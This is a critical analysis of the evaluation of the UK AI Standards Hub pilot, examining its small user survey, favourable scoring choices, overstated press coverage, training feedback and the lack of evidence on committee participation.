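DSIT, which had funded the pilot, surveyed users between 15 February and 15 March 2023 and received 29 responses, equal to 3.34% of the website's accounts. It also interviewed 16 people from a range of sectors. The evaluators, Oxford Information Labs, sent their own questionnaire to DSIT and the three partners, and read the partners' monitoring reports and material from the Turing Institute, which had held focus groups at two points in the pilot.

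The consultancy's analysis was therefore independent, but the Hub's funder and lead partner collected the evidence from users. This may have made users more polite, particularly in the interviews, because the survey was anonymous but interviewees had to ask for anonymity, as five of the 16 did. Taylor and colleagues do not explain how DSIT chose the interviewees.

Many respondents had heard of the Hub from the partners or DSIT, so the survey probably over-represented people already in those organisations' networks. They were not all experts, though, as most rated their understanding of technical standards before they found the Hub as limited or partial.

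The evaluators did not expect the Hub to achieve its long-term goals in six months, so they counted any step towards them as positive. This is a reasonable way to describe early progress, but it made a favourable verdict likely, because almost any organisation that runs events and publishes courses for six months will have taken some steps towards its goals.

### What the survey found

The table shows the main survey results. The last column gives a 95% Wilson interval, the range of values for all users that would fit the result reasonably well if the respondents had been a random sample.

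| What respondents judged | Positive answers | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hub's resources met their expectations | 17 of 28 | 61% | 42–76% |
| The Hub helps the UK AI community influence and engage with standards | 17 of 25 | 68% | 48–83% |
| The Hub is a good place to collaborate and share knowledge | probably 14 of 17 | 82.4% | 59–94% |
| The Hub helps give the UK an internationally recognised voice in AI standards | 16 of 24 | 67% | 47–82% |

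The intervals are wide. Even with a random sample, the share of users who thought the Hub was helping people influence standards could have been anywhere from just under half to more than four-fifths.

The figure of 14 out of 17 is an inference. Taylor and colleagues give 82.4% in their text without saying how many people answered, but 14 out of 17 is the only whole-number fraction with 29 or fewer respondents that rounds to 82.4%. If the inference is right, the most impressive percentage in the evaluation is based on the fewest answers, and 12 of the 29 respondents either skipped the question or were left out of the calculation.

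The respondents were not a random sample, so the uncertainty is greater than the intervals indicate. Nobody knows how much this affected the results. If, for illustration, people who thought the Hub was helping were three times as likely to complete the survey as everyone else, a result of 68% among respondents would correspond to about 41% among all users.

The scoring also favoured the Hub. On questions with a scale from 1 to 10, the evaluators counted scores of 6 to 10 as positive, 5 as neutral and 1 to 4 as negative, so a random answer had a 50% chance of being positive and a 40% chance of being negative. They called the positive group "promoters", a term normally used in customer surveys for people who give 9 or 10 out of 10.

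However, only three of the 25 people who answered the question about influencing standards gave a negative score, as did four of the 28 who rated the resources. The survey is decent evidence that the Hub pleased many of the users who were engaged enough to respond.

The 68% figure is much weaker evidence about participation. These respondents agreed that the Hub was helping the UK AI community "in influencing and engaging in" the development of standards effectively. That statement covers other people as well as the respondent. It also combines influence with engagement, so someone might have agreed because the Hub ran good events, without believing that anyone had influenced a standard.

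The survey did not measure learning either. Its questions covered how well people had understood standards before they found the Hub, and whether they had been engaged with the standardisation process, but it had no matching questions about the period afterwards. Participants did tell the evaluators that they had learned things, which is some evidence of learning, but there is no comparison of the same people before and after.

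Taylor and colleagues also report two different results for the same statement on international influence, 67% of 24 people and 56% of 25. One of the results is probably mislabelled, because the questionnaire contained three similar statements, about the UK's voice in standards development, market behaviour and policy. Their summary uses the 67% figure.

### What the evaluators said about the limits

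Taylor and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They warn that a few answers can change the percentages a great deal, and that disengaged users were less likely to respond. They compared the survey with the interviews, questionnaire and monitoring reports to get a more representative picture. They also stress that they were judging only six months' work.

Comparing sources helps most when their biases differ. Here, the survey respondents and interviewees had all had contact with the Hub and were willing to spend time discussing it, while the partners were assessing their own work. None of the sources included the views of a small firm or charity that had never heard of the Hub, or had looked at the website once and left.

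Standards take years to write, so the Hub could not be expected to have influenced published ones in such a short time. The short timescale does less to justify the lack of figures on participation, because people can apply to a committee or comment on a draft within six months. The partners could have asked new applicants and commenters whether the Hub had prompted them.

Other accounts of the findings largely left out the caveats. DSIT's *AI Standards Hub* page repeats the headline percentages without saying how many people answered and refers to "the great impact the Hub has had so far". The AI Standards Hub told its newsletter subscribers that the findings showed "impressive impact". IT Brief UK's *UK hailed as leader in setting artificial intelligence standards says Oxford* (2023) reported that 67% considered the Hub the UK's premier body for leading international conversations about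 AI standards. Some interviewees had described the Hub in roughly those terms, but the 67% figure came from responses to a different statement.

### What people said about the training

The interviews are more useful than the percentages for understanding why training might matter. Interviewees called standards development "impenetrable" to outsiders, and some found the international system disorganised and excessively political. They credited the AI Standards Hub with giving them clear information about it.

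Participants said that live sessions and other training had helped them understand how SDOs write standards, how to contribute, and the strengths and weaknesses of AI standards. One civil society interviewee said that training like the Hub's let people contribute more effectively than by "just turning up and casting a vote". This is plausible, since a committee member who cannot follow a draft can do little besides vote. But it is one person's opinion, and Taylor and colleagues give no example of a comment or proposal that improved because of the training.

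Private-sector respondents said they were most interested in e-learning and live training. There were probably about ten of them, if their share of the survey was close to their 35.8% share of the Hub's users. Across all sectors, respondents ranked community and collaboration as the most important of the Hub's four pillars and put events for giving input into standards among the Hub's three most critical activities, so there was some demand for taking part as well as learning.

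Every academic who responded to the survey thought the Hub was helping the UK AI community engage with standards development. The evaluation's text does not give the number of academics, but it must have been small, since the survey covered only 29 people.

### What remained weak

The partners reported limited involvement by civil society, although interviewees from civil society gave some of the warmest praise. One called the Hub "a fantastic initiative" and wanted it to grow. The few who came may have liked it, and their praise suggests that the Hub's main difficulty with charities and consumer groups was getting them to come.

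Interest was also concentrated around London. The partners suggested holding events in several cities and funding travel. They held the AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2026* in Glasgow and online, a step in that direction. There are no figures on whether more people from outside London now take part in standards work.

The partners also had trouble turning discussions into collaborations, and the later silence on the forum suggests that the problem continued, at least online. Users had asked for ways to work together, including interactive sessions and support for their own projects. Some wanted the Hub to hold preliminary consultations on AI standards and report the problems to the government. The 2025 session on ETSI's security standard came fairly close to this.

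Many of the other requests were for practical help. Participants wanted:

- simpler material for start-ups and others with little time to follow standards
- guidance for particular sectors
- more explanation of how to take part in SDOs
- chances to try out individual standards and compare experiences

These requests reflect a difference between using standards and writing them. Interviewees pointed out that many organisations get involved mainly to apply a standard. A small firm may want to know how to comply with ISO/IEC 42001 without wanting to join the committee that writes it. Meeting these requests would make the Hub more useful, but would not necessarily bring new people into drafting groups.

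### The certificate and the fellowship

The partners proposed expanding the training to cover healthcare, transport, employment, financial services, energy and online safety.

There is no sign that the AI Standards Hub created the fellowship the partners had suggested, and it is unclear whether their proposed certificate in AI standards skills went ahead. NPL's certificate in trustworthy AI is much narrower, since it covers a single introductory course.

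A European scheme gives some idea of what a fellowship might cost and how many people would want one. StandICT.eu (2025), which funds European experts to work on technology standards, received 120 applications in its mid-2025 call and funded 42 people with a total of €313,391, or about €7,500 each. A similar scheme for ten people would cost roughly €75,000, plus administration. The number of applications suggests that money attracts people to standards work, although some applicants may have been willing to do it anyway.

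*Shaping Tomorrow* (2026), the UK government's strategy for digital standards, promises grant schemes, mentoring and placements. These could serve the same purpose as a fellowship, but the strategy does not assign them to the Hub or set a budget for them. It names the Hub among the initiatives that should help people overcome barriers to joining SDOs.

### The recommendations, and a later evaluation

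Taylor and colleagues made five recommendations. They advised the partners to spend the next six months planning for the following two or three years and seeking income from outside government. They wanted the Hub to involve more people from under-represented groups and regions, and to choose carefully among users' many requests. They asked for a clearer international strategy, since users did not know whether they were supposed to commit their own resources to international committees. They also recommended better monitoring, with targets based on the pilot's results.

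The partners were interested in measuring increases in UK participation, but the pilot provided a baseline only for measures such as accounts and event attendance. Without a count of how many people from each group were commenting or sitting on committees, later evaluators could not tell directly whether participation had risen.

The government later commissioned another evaluation. Contracts Finder (2025), the official register of public contracts, records a £49,860 award to the consultancy Europe Economics for work from August 2025 to February 2026. According to the notice on Stotles' *AI Standards Hub Evaluation (Phase 2)* page, the evaluation covers April 2023 to March 2025. Two years is long enough for someone to take a course, join a committee and work on a draft.

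Users also received a 15-minute survey for an independent evaluation that DSIT had commissioned, apparently this one. The invitation mentions engagement with AI standards, awareness, training and collaboration. It does not show whether the survey covered joining committees or submitting comments.

As of December 2026, more than nine months after the contract ended, the government does not appear to have published the Europe Economics report. The break-up of DSIT in July may have delayed it. There is no reason to assume the results were bad, but the public evidence on users' experience still covers nothing after the pilot.

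### Whether committee membership changed

The only published breakdown of ART/1's members also dates from 2023. In *Formal AI Standardization*, Jones and Tan (2023) called the membership "growing" but gave no earlier total. Their slides mention a government white paper from March 2023, the last month of the pilot, so the figures are too late to show the committee's make-up before the Hub opened.

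BSI does not appear to have published a comparable breakdown for any other year. In June 2026, BSI's public page for ART/1 listed the committee's standards but not its members. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the proportion of SMEs, academics or non-profits has changed since 2023.

Even a series of such breakdowns would have gaps. If the chart follows the order of its labels, 16% of the members, or about 19 people, were "individual experts". Some of them might have been consultants working alone or academics who joined as individuals. If a small firm's founder moved into or out of this category, the figures would change even though the members were the same people.

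Taylor and colleagues do not identify anyone who joined a committee because of the Hub. Their clearest example of participation is the workshop for certification bodies, which are not among the under-represented groups. Nobody has published a count of how many people from SMEs, civil society and academic research went from the Hub's training or events to a committee, or how many comments they submitted.

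BSI could also have contributed to any rise in SME membership. It runs a separate programme to help SMEs with AI and standards, which includes training, webinars and a community of more than 400 members.

Better figures may become available, because the UK government promised in its June 2026 strategy to monitor British participation in standards work and report publicly each year on the strategy's progress. The first report would be due by about mid-2027. The strategy includes no commitment to separate figures for SMEs, charities or researchers, and it named DSIT, which no longer exists, as the department in charge of digital standards.
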